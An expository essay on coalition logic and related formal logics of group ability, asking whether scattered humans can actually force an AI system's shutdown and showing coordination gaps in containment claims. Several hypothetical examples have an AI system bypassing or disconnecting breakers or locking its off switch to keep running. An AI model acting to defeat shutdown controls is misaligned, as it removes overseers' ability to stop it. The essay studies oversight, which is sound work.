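# Whether humanity as a coalition can force outcomes it cannot coordinate on

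## What it means for a group to be able to force an outcome

Coalition logic is a formal language for stating what a group of agents can bring about when everyone acts at the same time. *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games* (Pauly, 2002) built it on game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which the result depends on several people's choices. Computer scientists use it and related logics to reason about systems with many interacting parts, and the study of voting uses closely related mathematics. Coalition logic also gives a precise meaning to "humanity can still switch the AI system off", a claim about billions of people, most of whom have never communicated with each other. In that sense, the claim may be true even though those people have no way to find the joint action that would do it, agree on it, or carry it out. Whether such an ability amounts to power depends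 a good deal on the details of the definition.

### Game forms, coalitions and joint actions

The definition starts from a *game form*, which specifies the agents, the actions open to each, and the outcome of every combination of actions. It assigns outcomes to combinations because listing each agent's powers separately is not enough. Pauly points out that if one person can bring about one result and a second person a different one, separate lists don't specify what happens when both act at once.

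A game form contains no preferences, and adding them turns it into a game in the usual sense. Pauly (2001), in *A Logical Framework for Coalitional Effectivity in Dynamic Procedures*, grants that nobody could predict what agents will do without knowing their preferences, but the logic concerns only what agents can do.

A *coalition* is any set of agents. Unlike a political coalition, it needs no organisation, agreement or shared aim, so four people picked at random from a telephone directory are a coalition. A single agent also counts, as does the set of all agents. A coalition's *joint action* consists of one action for each member.

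Voting rules can give a group the power to force an outcome whether or not its members are on speaking terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasoning About Power in Games* (2017) uses the example of the Council of the early European Economic Community, where France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A proposal from the Commission needed twelve votes, so France, Germany and Italy could pass one whatever the others did. The three small states had five votes between them and could neither pass a proposal nor block it. Luxembourg's vote never affected the result on these proposals, because every other state had an even number of votes and no combination of them could total eleven. For acts that did not come from the Commission, the twelve votes had to come from at least four states, so the three large states could not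 pass one alone.

A coalition C has *coalitional ability* for an outcome φ, written [C]φ, when some joint action of its members guarantees φ whatever the other agents do. Wang (2026), in *A Logic of Inability*, gives the formal clause (with ⟨C⟩φ in place of [C]φ), which comes to this:

[C]φ is true at state s exactly when ∃a ∀b: φ is true at o(s, a, b)

Here a ranges over the joint actions of C, b ranges over the joint actions of everyone outside C, and o assigns an outcome to each combination. The formula means that there is a joint action of the coalition such that, for every response of the others, φ results. The order of "there is" and "for every" matters, as a small example will show.

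### Three operators and two breakers

Three operators sit in separate rooms. Each must pull one of two breakers, A or B. An AI system stops if all three pull the same breaker and otherwise keeps running. The system is a fourth agent, but none of its actions changes what the breakers do. The operators' choices can combine in eight ways, and the system stops in two of them, when everyone pulls A or everyone pulls B.

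The three operators together have the coalitional ability to stop the system. They can all pull breaker A or all pull breaker B, and either joint action works whatever the system does. No operator has this ability alone, because a colleague may pull the other breaker. Two operators cannot guarantee a stop either, but they can guarantee that the system keeps running by pulling different breakers. The AI system cannot guarantee that it keeps running, because the three operators can force a stop (logicians call this property regularity).

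So the group has a power that none of its members has even in part, which is not unusual. Pauly's 2001 article reports his proof from a year earlier that in every game form except a dictatorship, where one agent's choice settles the outcome, the whole group can force something that no individual can force alone.

The formula "the three operators can stop the system" remains true even if the operators have never met, have no telephone and do not know one another's names. The definition depends only on the agents, their actions and the outcomes, which are the same for these strangers as for a crew that has trained together for years. But if each stranger chooses by tossing a coin, the system stops one time in four.

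Two of the operators, acting as a coalition, can stop the system if they pull the same way as the third, but no single pair of pulls stops it against both of the third operator's options. They would have the power to stop the system if the definition let their choice depend on what the third operator pulls. The definition is stricter and requires one pair of pulls that works in either case, so they do not have that power. In general, a coalition must have an action that works without any knowledge of what outsiders will do.

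The definition is as lenient as possible towards members of the coalition. The words "there is a joint action" cover every combination of the three operators' pulls, as if one person controlled all three breakers. An operator whom the definition treats as the worst possible adversary outside the coalition is assumed to take whatever action helps most once inside it, even if nothing about that person has changed. Most of the doubts about applying the notion to a scattered population come from this assumption about members.

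A coalition that is able to ensure an outcome may still not achieve it. As Wang notes, it may fail to choose an action that ensures the outcome, as when the three operators pull A, A and B. Nor does inability make an outcome impossible. No single operator can *guarantee* a stop, yet the system stops whenever the three happen to match, so inability in Wang's sense is a rather weak condition. This matters for the containment of AI systems, one of Wang's own applications, because a system with no guaranteed way out may still get out if its overseers make a mistake. Containment would be worth relying on if the overseers could guarantee that the system stays in, or if no combination of actions would let it out.

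If a claim that a coalition can force an outcome is false, no joint action by its members guarantees that outcome, however well they organise. For example, two operators who cannot guarantee a stop against an uncooperative third still cannot do so with a month to prepare and an open telephone line. A true claim means that a winning joint action exists, but not that the members will ever find it.

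### From one step to many

Pauly's models attach a game form to every state of the world, and the outcomes are themselves states, so play can continue from there. But in coalition logic, [C]φ concerns only the next state. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman extended the idea to whole courses of events in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (2002). Their logic, ATL, can express that a coalition is able to reach some condition eventually or to maintain it forever. The one-step part of ATL is essentially coalition logic in different notation, as *Model Theory and Proof Theory of Coalgebraic Predicate Logic* (2017) notes.

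ATL replaces the joint action with a strategy, which is a rule that fixes the next move after each possible course of play so far. Alur et al. explain when an ATL formula is true by describing a game between two imaginary players. At every step, a "protagonist" chooses for all the agents in the coalition, and an "antagonist" chooses for everyone else. The coalition can force the outcome if the protagonist has a strategy that wins whatever the antagonist does.

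Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) was designed to specify how hardware and software components behave in surroundings that the designer does not control. In one example, several processors share a memory. ATL can express that a given processor will get its turn to read and write no matter what the others do, whereas an older logic could express only that all the processors together might let it.

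Treating a coalition as a single protagonist makes sense for a designed system, because one engineering team can often program every component on its side and so install the joint strategy itself. Three operators in three rooms have nobody to program them in this way. If the breakers reset every minute and the operators may try again, then under ATL they can eventually stop the system, because a single protagonist pulling the breakers for all three would succeed on the first attempt.

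STIT, short for "seeing to it that", comes from the philosophy of action and arrives at the same idea of group ability. Its models represent possible futures, and an agent's choice rules some of them out. An agent sees to it that φ when φ holds in every future the choice leaves open. On the standard definition, a group sees to it that φ when φ holds in every future compatible with all its members' choices. The group is able to see to it that φ when some combination of choices available to its members would guarantee φ.

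Khaitovich (2023) points out in *Fixing Group STIT* that this language can express what coalition logic expresses about a group's abilities and also what a group has actually done. In this language, if three strangers all happen to pull A, the group has seen to it that the system stops, although no member has. The description would be the same if they had planned it for a week. Khaitovich lists shared agency and group formation among the philosophical issues that group STIT raises.

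Goranko, Jamroga and Turrini, in *Strategic Games and Truly Playable Effectivity Functions*, mention several formal results that connect ATL and STIT to coalition logic. All three logics are lenient about a group's members in the same way. They count a group as able to force an outcome if some combination of its members' choices would guarantee it, without requiring that anything bring that combination about.

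### Communication, agreement and binding commitment

Pauly's 2001 article describes its subject as what groups can achieve "by coordinated action". [C]φ is probably best read informally in the same way, to mean that the members of C could guarantee φ if they were coordinated. An actual group may fail to be coordinated for several quite different reasons.

One is *communication*, through which members learn what the others will do. Suppose all three operators want the system off, know how the breakers work, and don't care which one they use. They may still fail, because none of them knows which breaker the others will pull. Knowing more about the situation would not help. The players in the games of Pauly's 2001 article already know everything except one another's simultaneous moves, and the operators can fail for lack of that alone. A message reading "pull A" would solve the problem if all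 three heard it in time.

*Agreement* means settling on one plan, and people can fail to reach it even when they communicate perfectly. Suppose the operators are on a conference call, and breaker A also cuts the power to the first operator's home town while B cuts it to the second's. Both would rather lose their own town's power than leave the system running, but each would prefer that the other's town lost power, so the call may end with nothing settled. Game theorists use a similar example called "Bach or Stravinsky", in which two people want to attend a concert together but disagree about the composer. In the version that Goranko and colleagues use, attending the preferred concert together is worth 2 to a player, attending the other concert together is worth 1, and going separately is worth 0. They then remove these payoffs, as coalition logic requires. In the resulting game form, the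 pair can force either shared concert, while each person alone can only rule one of them out. The game form doesn't include the disagreement, and the pair has the same ability whether or not they disagree.

The operators may also agree on A and then not do it. A *binding commitment* is a promise that a member cannot gain by breaking when the time comes to act. Suppose someone who profits from the AI system has offered the third operator a large sum to keep it running. The third operator agrees to the plan on the call, then pulls B. The group had the information and the plan it needed, but nothing gave the third operator enough incentive to keep to the plan. This problem does not arise in the original story, where all three want the system off, because an operator who expects the others to pull A has no reason to pull B. How much commitment a group needs therefore depends on its members' preferences,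 which a game form omits.

A group does not always need all three. Operators who agreed on A last year don't need a telephone today, as long as each remembers the plan and trusts the others to remember it. The telephone, the quarrel over the two towns and the bribe don't affect how the breakers work. The same two of the eight combinations stop the system in every version of the story, so the formula for the operators' power to stop it is true in every version.

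## The axioms of coalition logic and what they assume about groups

The formula for the three operators' power to stop the AI system is true whether they are strangers or a trained crew, so any general law about such formulas must hold in both cases. *A minimal coalition logic* (Li and Ju, 2024) lists five of these laws as the axioms of Pauly's system. In the table, N is the coalition of all agents, ∅ is the coalition with no members, ⊤ is a statement that is always true, and ⊥ is a contradiction.

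| Axiom | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | [C]⊤ | Every coalition can force what is true in any case. |
| Liveness | ¬[C]⊥ | No coalition can force a contradiction. |
| Monotonicity | [C](φ ∧ ψ) → [C]φ | A coalition that can force two things at once can force the first of them. |
| Superadditivity | ([C]φ ∧ [D]ψ) → [C ∪ D](φ ∧ ψ), if C and D have no member in common | If two separate coalitions can force φ and ψ respectively, their union can force both at once. |
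| Grand-coalition maximality | ¬[∅]¬φ → [N]φ | All agents together can force anything that is not already ruled out. |

The rest of the system is ordinary propositional logic and a rule that lets equivalent statements replace each other. Pauly proved that the system yields every formula that is true in all models, and no others. Safety, liveness and monotonicity are mostly technical conditions. The substantial assumptions about groups are in superadditivity and grand-coalition maximality.

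### Superadditivity and who does what

Wang spells out the proof of superadditivity, which combines two joint actions. Suppose coalition C has a joint action a that guarantees φ, and coalition D has a joint action b that guarantees ψ. No one belongs to both coalitions, so a and b never assign two actions to the same person, and they can be combined into one joint action for the union of C and D. Since a guarantees φ whatever people outside C do, it still guarantees φ when D's members carry out b and everyone outside the union does anything at all. By the same reasoning, b guarantees ψ, so the combined joint action guarantees both.

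The condition that the coalitions share no members is essential, because the three operators can force the system to stop or force it to keep running, but not both at once.

The proof also requires the agents' choices to be *independent*, so that C can still carry out a when D carries out b. Game forms guarantee this because they assign an outcome to every combination of individual actions. If one person's action could make another's impossible, C and D might not be able to carry out a and b together.

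Logicians usually discuss the independence assumption. A second assumption is easier to miss because it enters with the choice of a and b in the proof.

Suppose gas is leaking in a building where Ann and Ben are working. Somebody has to close the valve at the north end, and somebody has to unlock the gate at the south end for the fire crew. Each has time for only one duty, and nobody has told them who should do which. Either can guarantee either duty, whatever the other does, so the formulas [Ann]valve, [Ann]gate, [Ben]valve and [Ben]gate are all true.

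Take Ann's power over the valve and Ben's power over the gate. By superadditivity, the two of them can force both duties to be done:

[Ann, Ben](valve ∧ gate)

Ann's power over the gate and Ben's power over the valve lead to the same formula. The two derivations correspond to different plans, but the formula doesn't show which plan it came from, and Ann and Ben need to know that. If each picks a duty by tossing a coin, they both run to the same end of the building half the time.

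The coordination assumption enters with the choice of premises. A logician who writes "[Ann]valve and [Ben]gate" has already decided who does which job, and the proof is then easy. The conclusion means that some joint action would get both jobs done, not that Ann and Ben, as they stand, can do them both.

In a building where Ann can reach only the valve and Ben only the gate, the same formula is true of the pair, but they have no coordination problem because each has only one useful thing to do. Giving Ann access to the gate and Ben access to the valve lets each do more alone, and this creates the coordination problem, though the formula for what they can do together doesn't change. For people who cannot communicate, a notion of ability that accounts for this problem has to give up superadditivity.

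*Collective Agency and Coalitional Power in Games* (2025) makes a related objection, that coalition logic "assumes a priori the existence of enforceable cooperative mechanisms". Its example is the oil alliance OPEC+ in 2020. Saudi Arabia and Russia could together keep production down, but each had an incentive to overproduce while the other cut, and the arrangement ended in a price war. The article proposes a stronger notion of ability that requires a *stable* joint action, roughly one that no member has reason to abandon. Under this notion, superadditivity fails whether members are cautious, deviating only if they are sure to end up better off, or bold, deviating if they might.

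This deals with broken promises, but it wouldn't help Ann and Ben, who both want both duties done. If Ann is at the valve and Ben at the gate, neither has any reason to switch, and the same is true if they trade places. Both assignments are stable, so the pair also has the stronger ability, but they may still both go to the valve. The charge that coalition logic assumes a mechanism for enforcing cooperation also seems slightly off. Another passage in the same article is closer to the formal definition, which neither includes nor requires such a mechanism. There, it is enough that there is a joint action "that the agents could happen to do".

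### What everyone together can do

Grand-coalition maximality looks obscure because it refers to the empty coalition. This coalition has no members, so its only joint action is to do nothing, and every agent is outside it. [∅]φ therefore means that φ will be true whatever anyone does. If ¬φ is not inevitable in this sense, some combination of everyone's actions leads to φ. That combination is a joint action of all the agents, and nobody is left outside to prevent φ, so all the agents together can force it.

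The grand coalition can therefore force an outcome if and only if that outcome is possible. Wang proves the same equivalence in terms of inability, showing that all agents together are unable to force an outcome if and only if every combination of actions rules it out.

This lets some very large claims about humanity follow from weak premises. If a model's only agents are human beings, and at least one combination of their choices leads to a world without war, then humanity can force a world without war. The derivation needs no premise about diplomacy, trust or institutions, and it would hold even if no two people had ever spoken. Someone who denies that humanity can end war is almost certainly not denying that such a combination exists.

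Once an AI system is one of the agents, "everyone together" includes it. Suppose the system in the operators' story could disconnect both breakers. The operators could no longer guarantee a stop, but a stop would remain possible, since the system might leave the breakers connected while all three operators pulled A. By maximality, the four agents together can still force a stop, but only because the coalition includes the system and the definition assumes that members take whatever action helps most. What all agents can do together is therefore no evidence of what the humans can do against the system.

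### Regularity and the operators' AI system

Regularity is missing from the list of axioms because it follows from them. In symbols, with N∖C for everyone outside C:

[C]φ → ¬[N∖C]¬φ

If a coalition can force φ, everyone else together cannot force not-φ. Pauly calls this "a basic consistency requirement", since otherwise both sides could use their powers at once and produce an inconsistent result. To derive it, suppose C could force φ and the remaining agents could force not-φ. The two coalitions have no member in common, so by superadditivity all agents together could force "φ and not-φ". But by liveness, no coalition can force a contradiction.

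Pasting the two sides' actions together is harmless in this proof because the sides are opponents and don't need to agree. The combined joint action is what happens when both sides act at the same moment, so the proof requires only that their choices be independent.

Now let C be the three operators in the original story, where the AI system cannot interfere with the breakers, and let φ be "the system stops". The operators can force a stop, so by regularity the system cannot force itself to keep running.

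This is mathematically correct. The system cannot force itself to keep running because it has no action that works against all eight combinations of pulls, including three pulls of A.

The same statement is misleading as a report of who is in control. "The AI system cannot force itself to keep running" suggests that the operators are holding it in check. But suppose that the operators, who have never met, pull A, A and B every morning from habit. The system runs for years because the operators never match, so it doesn't need the power to force this result. The statement is still true, because the operators could stop the system by playing either of the two matching combinations, even though they never do.

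The gap grows with the number of people. If 31 operators had to match and each tossed a coin, they would stop the system about once in a billion attempts. By regularity, the system would still be unable to force itself to keep running, as with three operators. The premise that the operators can force a stop assumes that they coordinate, and regularity turns that premise into a limit on the AI system. Any doubt that the premise describes real power over the system therefore applies to the conclusion too.

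The reverse inference fails, because the humans may be unable to shut down the AI system even if it cannot guarantee its own survival. Pauly calls the property that would allow this inference *maximality*. The axiom requires it only for the grand coalition, and game forms often lack it for other coalitions.

Suppose the system can bypass one breaker, and must choose which one at the moment the operators pull. It stops only if all three operators pull the breaker it did not bypass. The system cannot guarantee that it keeps running, because the operators might all pull that breaker. They cannot guarantee a stop either, because the system might bypass the one they choose. Wang proves the general point with "matching pennies", a similar game in which one player wins if two coins match, the other wins if they differ, and neither can force a win.

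### The logics of inability

Statements about what an AI system cannot force are the subject of two papers that Wang published in 2026. In *A Logic of Inability*, Wang defines inability as the plain negation of coalitional ability, ¬[C]φ. This adds no expressive power, and whatever coalitional ability assumes about a group's members carries over to its negation. (Wang's printed list of axioms also leaves out monotonicity, which doesn't follow from the other four, but the underlying definition of ability is Pauly's, so monotonicity holds anyway.)

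This definition does not count the three strangers as unable to stop the system. There is a reasonable sense in which they can't stop it, but the new operator can't express that sense. Wang acknowledges that the logic does not distinguish real inability from a group's ignorance of what it can do, and does not model a group that becomes able through coordination. Cooperation appears only in comparisons between coalitions, as when two people can together force an outcome that neither can force alone. Wang takes this to show that cooperation can overcome individual limits, but the proof requires only that a suitable pair of actions exists.

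In *Beyond Ability*, Wang (2026) argues that saying only that a coalition cannot force φ is too coarse, because it may still be able to force not-φ. Wang calls this case *adverse determination*. For example, a board member may be able to veto a motion but not pass it. A coalition has *full inability* if it can force neither φ nor not-φ, *full control* if it can force either, and *positive determination* if it can force φ but not not-φ. Wang's example of positive determination is a monitor who can trigger an emergency shutdown but can't stop other monitors from triggering it.

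Applied to the question of whether the system stops, these categories sort the parties in the original breaker story as follows.

| Coalition | Can force a stop | Can force continued running | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator | No | No | Full inability |
| Two operators | No | Yes | Adverse determination |
| Three operators | Yes | Yes | Full control |
| The AI system | No | No | Full inability |

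Wang derives from regularity that if a coalition has full control over an outcome, everyone else is fully unable to determine it, as the last two rows illustrate. Wang also suggests that a secure container for an AI system may need to make the system fully unable to determine critical safety variables, and describes full inability as "complete strategic neutralization". The system in the breaker story meets that standard, yet it keeps running on three days out of four if the operators toss coins. A certificate of full inability therefore shows that the system can't determine the outcome by its own actions, but is no evidence that anyone else will determine it.

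The table also puts a single operator in the same category as the AI system, even though an operator's pull can decide the result and the system's actions never affect the breakers. Wang's notion of a *dummy player*, an agent who adds nothing to any coalition's power over the outcome, distinguishes them. The AI system is a dummy with respect to stopping, and the operators are not, since adding the third operator to the other two gives them the power to force a stop. But this too compares what coalitions could do if they cooperated ideally. Wang writes that the players in matching pennies lack control individually "while coordination restores it", but the formula for the pair's control is true whether or not they coordinate.

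### The representation theorem and its correction

A cleverer set of axioms about coalitional ability could not separate the strangers from the crew, and Pauly's *representation theorem* helps to explain why. The theorem concerns *effectivity functions*, which list, for each coalition, every set of outcomes within which the coalition can keep the result. Every game form produces an effectivity function. Pauly claimed that the functions produced this way are exactly the *playable* ones, which satisfy the set versions of the five axioms. If so, the axioms capture exactly the powers that come from combining individual actions.

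Goranko and colleagues showed in 2013 that half of this claim is false. Every game form produces a playable table, but some playable tables come from no game form. Their counterexample has one player, and its outcomes are the natural numbers. The player can force the result into any infinite set but not into any finite set. The empty coalition can force it into any set that omits only finitely many numbers. This example meets all five conditions. Superadditivity holds, for instance, because an infinite set remains infinite after the removal of finitely many members.

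No game form fits this table. In a one-player game form, each action leads to a single number, say 7, so the player could force the result into the set containing only 7. The table excludes that set because it is finite. Goranko and colleagues instead use the empty coalition's list, which in any game form has a smallest set, containing just the outcomes that can actually occur. The counterexample has no smallest set, because removing a number from any set on the list leaves a smaller set that is also on the list.

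They repaired the theorem by defining a narrower class of *truly playable* functions, which match game forms exactly. The two classes differ only when there are infinitely many outcomes, and no formula of coalition logic can distinguish them, so Pauly's axioms need no change. The correction does not affect coordination either, because the counterexample has only one player.

A finite case shows more clearly what the theorem leaves out. Goranko and colleagues write out the table for two concertgoers who must choose between Bach and Stravinsky. Together they can force any of three outcomes: both hear Bach, they go separately, or both hear Stravinsky. Ann and Ben's table is identical if "both hear Bach" becomes "only the valve is closed", "they go separately" becomes "both duties are done", and "both hear Stravinsky" becomes "only the gate is open". The concertgoers need to make the same choice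 and Ann and Ben need to make different ones, yet the two pairs have exactly the same powers. No axiom about those powers could show that either pair has a coordination problem, let alone whether it has solved it.

The theorem also means that a coalition has no power beyond what its members' actions produce. *Collective Agency and Coalitional Power in Games* finds this too restrictive, because a hiring committee or a company board has powers that do not derive directly from its members. A game form can represent much of this authority through its rules, which can make an appointment the outcome whenever enough members vote for it, but it leaves out the meeting where the members settle on a candidate.

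### A logic with fewer assumptions

Li and Ju try to find how little a logic of group ability needs to assume, and they drop three assumptions. *Seriality* means that every coalition always has some available joint action, which seems wrong for a game that has ended. The proof of superadditivity relies on *independence*. *Determinism* means that only one outcome is possible once all agents have chosen. Without these assumptions, safety, superadditivity and grand-coalition maximality are no longer laws. Liveness and monotonicity still hold, as does the principle that a coalition never loses power by gaining members.

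Determinism fails when two people throw dice and the higher number wins. The first player may win, but the two players together cannot force that outcome, so what is possible is no longer the same as what everyone together can bring about. Ordinary coalition logic can mimic this by treating the environment as an extra agent, so that "everyone together" includes the dice.

Independence fails when a room has two people and one chair, because either person can sit but they can't both sit. Li and Ju reject the reply that both can *try* to sit, which would restore independence. On that reading, every joint action would be available, so calling one available would be pointless. The result of both people trying would also be uncertain, which would conflict with determinism.

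Their logic therefore works with *conditionally* available actions, which an agent can perform provided the others' actions don't prevent it. This weakens regularity as well. The first person can guarantee "I am sitting" by taking the chair, and the second can guarantee that the first is not sitting by taking it instead. These abilities don't contradict each other, because the two people can't both use them. The same could happen with an AI system if its off switch were on a console that accepted one user at a time. The operator could log in and stop the system, and the system could log in and lock the switch. Both would have an ability in this weaker sense, and the result would depend on which logged in first.

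Dropping these assumptions does not help with coordination. In another of Li and Ju's examples, Adam and Bob are trapped in a laboratory with one gas mask and a container that might leak toxic gas. Each can guarantee his own survival by wearing the mask, but no joint action guarantees that both survive. Ann and Ben's problem is instead that two assignments would work and they don't know which one they are carrying out. Their building satisfies all three dropped assumptions, so in the minimal logic, as in Pauly's, the pair can force both duties to be done.

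Li and Ju say explicitly that availability depends on what can happen in the world. A coalition may have an available joint action without knowing about it or wanting to perform it. They use the same reasoning to defend the principle that extra members never reduce a coalition's power. They say the proverb that too many cooks spoil the broth concerns ability in some other sense. If Ann can close the valve alone, Ann and Ben can close it together, even if in practice each would leave it to the other.

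The minimal logic allows a model in which each operator can pull either breaker, but "everyone pulls A" and "everyone pulls B" are not available joint actions. Ordinary coalition logic doesn't allow this, because independence makes every combination of the operators' individual actions available. But such a model would misdescribe the three strangers' difficulty, because they do sometimes match by luck, and in Li and Ju's definition a joint action that can happen is available.

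## Joint ability when members cannot communicate

Coalition logic has a single formula for the three operators' power to stop the AI system. *The Logic of Joint Ability in Two-Player Tacit Games* (Hawke 2017) proposes a logic with two. The first is Pauly's, which Hawke interprets as what a coalition can guarantee if its members communicate reliably. The second expresses what they can guarantee even if they cannot communicate at all. Both apply to the same game forms, so they are easy to compare case by case.

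He takes his vocabulary from the economist John Harsanyi. In a *vocal* game the players can communicate at will, and in a *tacit* game the members of a coalition cannot reliably communicate. *Tacit ability* is the ability to guarantee an outcome in a tacit game.

### Two generals and three kinds of ignorance

Hawke starts with three versions of a well-known puzzle about two generals camped separately in the hills above an enemy fortress. Neither army is strong enough to win alone, but they will win if they attack at the same time.

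In one version, the generals know everything about the fortress and each other's aims, but they cannot send messages and never agreed on a time to attack. They may happen to attack at the same time, but they cannot guarantee it. This is a case of *almost perfect information*, in which a player may be unsure only of what the others are doing at the same moment.

In another version the generals can talk, so they can easily agree on a time to attack. But the enemy is stronger, an attack is sure to succeed only while the guard is changing, and neither general knows when that is. The generals have *imperfect information*, meaning they are uncertain about the current state of the game.

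The generals may instead be able to talk, but one of them is wrong about the game itself. She believes that her partner's army is incompetent and would hinder the attack, and that her own could win alone. Her mistake makes this a case of *incomplete information*.

In every version, some joint action would take the fortress, so Pauly's formula is true, but Hawke judges that the generals cannot enforce victory. A reliable messenger would help the generals who have no agreed time. The others can already talk but need a spy or a better opinion of their allies. Hawke's logic deals only with the lack of a reliable messenger.

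Hawke thinks that denying that people can use their ability to guarantee an outcome is essentially denying that they can guarantee it. He therefore sees little difference between saying that the generals lack the ability and saying that they have it but don't know how to use it.

### What the members know and want

Hawke isolates the effect of the lack of communication by assuming that members face no other obstacle. His assumptions rely on *common knowledge*. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

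He uses *solidarity* to mean that the members have common knowledge of who belongs to the coalition and that each of them will treat its goal as her own. *Minimal rationality* means that a member who has actions that guarantee the goal will take one of them, and that no member will take an action that guarantees failure. This is also common knowledge. *Complete information* makes the rules of the game common knowledge, including everyone's actions and all the outcomes, and *perfect information* makes the current state common knowledge.

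All of this is background that guides the choice of definition and does not appear in the models or formulas. In Hawke's view, coalition logic and ATL have a similar background but also assume that the members of a coalition can communicate. His own logic drops only that assumption. He also assumes that members cannot remove a coordination problem by describing it differently, so his logic leaves out the psychological cues that help people match their choices in practice.

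### Five small games

Before defining tacit ability, Hawke tests his intuitions on five games. In each, two agents, a and b, choose action 0 or action 1 at the same time. The table marks the combinations that achieve the goal, with a's action first. The last column gives the verdict for a pair who cannot communicate. A pair who can communicate is able to enforce every goal in the table.

| Game | Goal | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | Enforceable without communication |
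|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ | ✓ | – | – | ✓ | No |
| 2 | ψ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | Yes |
| 3 | ψ | ✓ | – | – | – | Yes |
| 4 | ψ₁ | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ | Yes |
| 4 | ψ₂ | ✓ | – | ✓ | ✓ | Yes |
| 4 | ψ₁ and ψ₂ | ✓ | – | – | ✓ | No |
| 5 | ψ₁ | ✓ | – | – | – | Yes |
| 5 | ψ₁ or ψ₂ | ✓ | – | – | ✓ | No |

Game 1 represents the generals who have no messenger and two possible hours for the attack. It is a *coordination problem*, in which several incompatible joint actions would win and each agent must fit her choice to the other's.

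In game 2, the pair fails only if both agents choose 1. Either agent can guarantee success by choosing 0, so both will choose 0 without needing to communicate.

In Game 3, the agents reach the goal only if both choose 0, so neither can guarantee it alone. An agent who chooses 1 ruins the goal whatever the other does. Each knows that the other wants the goal and will not ruin it, so both choose 0. If they could talk, they would reach the same result by agreement.

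Game 4 has the same structure as the building where Ann and Ben each have time for one duty. Let ψ₁ be "the valve is closed" and ψ₂ be "the gate is open". Action 0 means going to the valve for Ann and to the gate for Ben, and action 1 means the reverse. Either duty alone is like game 2, since one person can do it, but getting both done is the same as game 1.

In game 5 the goal ψ₁ requires both agents to choose 0, which they can do for the same reason as in game 3. The goal ψ₂ requires only that they choose the same action. They cannot enforce ψ₂, and they cannot enforce "ψ₁ or ψ₂" either, because in this game it is achieved by exactly the same combinations of actions as ψ₂.

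### Deleting the actions that would defeat the goal

A short procedure reproduces these verdicts. Write ((C))φ for "coalition C has tacit ability for φ". To find out whether it is true in a game with two agents:

1. Check that [C]φ is true, so that some joint action of C guarantees φ.
2. Delete every action that its agent knows would defeat the goal, meaning that it leads to not-φ whatever the partner does.
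3. Ask whether some member now has an action that leads to φ against everything the partner has left. If so, ((C))φ is true.

In game 3, the second step deletes action 1 for both agents, and action 0 is then certain to succeed. In game 2, the step deletes nothing, because action 1 also succeeds if the partner chooses 0, but action 0 guarantees success from the start. In game 1, the step also deletes nothing, and neither action guarantees a match, so the pair has no tacit ability.

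Two members will reach their goal if one of them has an action that guarantees it whichever of the surviving actions her partner takes. She will take that action because she is minimally rational, and her partner will take one of the actions that survived.

Hawke also gives a second version of the definition in terms of knowledge, and proves that the two are equivalent. Here each joint action counts as a possible world. An agent who has chosen her own action but cannot see her partner's cannot distinguish between worlds in which her own action is the same. She knows that φ will result, written Kᵢφ, if φ results in every world that she cannot distinguish from the actual one. K̂ᵢφ means that, for all she knows, φ may result. Then ((C))φ is true exactly when this formula is true of some joint action, with i ranging over the members of C:

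⟨⋀ᵢ K̂ᵢφ⟩ ⋁ᵢ Kᵢφ

The part in angle brackets removes every joint action in which some member knows that the goal will fail. The rest of the formula means that some member then knows that the goal will be achieved. The notation comes from public announcement logic, which describes how people's knowledge changes when a truth becomes public. Nobody announces anything in a tacit game, so the "announcement" is an inference that each member can make alone and rely on the others to make.

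In this framework, Pauly's operator corresponds to *distributed knowledge*, which is what the members would know if they pooled all their information. They would then know everyone's action, and therefore the outcome. Pauly's kind of ability thus depends on what the members know together, while the other kind depends on what at least one of them can work out alone.

### The laws that fail and the laws that survive

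Superadditivity fails for tacit ability. Ann can force the valve closed and Ben can force the gate open, but ((Ann, Ben))(valve ∧ gate) is false. Performing either duty leaves the goal possible, so no action is deleted, and neither person can guarantee both duties alone. The formula is true in the building where Ann can reach only the valve and Ben only the gate, because anyone who neglects the one duty within reach defeats the goal.

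Monotonicity also fails, which is more surprising: a group may be able to enforce a goal but not a weaker goal that follows from it. Game 5 can be restated with two operators who each pull either breaker A or breaker B. If their goal is that both pull A, they can enforce it, since pulling B would defeat it. If their goal is that both pull the same breaker, they can't, even though they would meet this goal whenever both pulled A.

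Operators who want to match cannot rely on each aiming for two pulls of A, because they could equally well aim for two pulls of B, and each would need to know which target the other had adopted. Solidarity makes the coalition's actual goal common knowledge, but not a narrower goal that one member picks in private. Members can work out what to do from a precise goal, but not always from a vague one. People who cannot communicate may therefore be able to ensure that everyone pulls A but unable to ensure that the system stops, even though the first would bring about the second.

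Tacit ability implies coalitional ability, and for a single agent the two are the same. In the two-agent logic, the pair has every ability that either agent has alone. Hawke proves that his axioms yield all the valid formulas and no others, and that a mechanical procedure can decide whether any formula is satisfiable.

Under the most informative of the new axioms, a pair has no tacit ability for a goal that neither member can force alone and neither can defeat alone. So if neither of two strangers can secure a goal alone, they can be sure of achieving it together only if at least one of them can prevent it alone. In game 3, each agent can tell what to do because a ruinous action exists.

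### A second way to win

The concertgoers have the same powers as Ann and Ben, and both pairs have a coordination problem. Hawke gives two other games in which the pairs also have the same powers, but only one pair has a coordination problem.

His games are abstract, but we can think of the agents as two operators of a system. In the first game, each operator has one working switch and one dead one, and the system stops if both pull their working switches. In the second, each has a dead switch and two working ones, A and B, and the system stops if both pull A or both pull B.

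In both games, the pair can force the system to stop and can force it to keep running. An operator alone can keep it running but cannot stop it. More generally, for every action or joint action a coalition has in one game, the coalition has one in the other game that guarantees at least as much. Logicians call this correspondence a *bisimulation*, and it implies that the same formulas of coalition logic are true in both games.

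The operators' tacit abilities differ between the two games. In the first, pulling the dead switch would defeat the goal, so both operators pull the working one. In the second, they also rule out the dead switch, but that leaves A and B, as in game 1. Since ((C))φ distinguishes the two games and no formula of coalition logic can, no such formula is equivalent to it.

Having more ways to achieve a goal can therefore make strangers less able to achieve it. If an engineer installed a second working switch as a backup, [C]φ would not change, but the operators would lose their tacit ability.

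### Outsiders who can interfere

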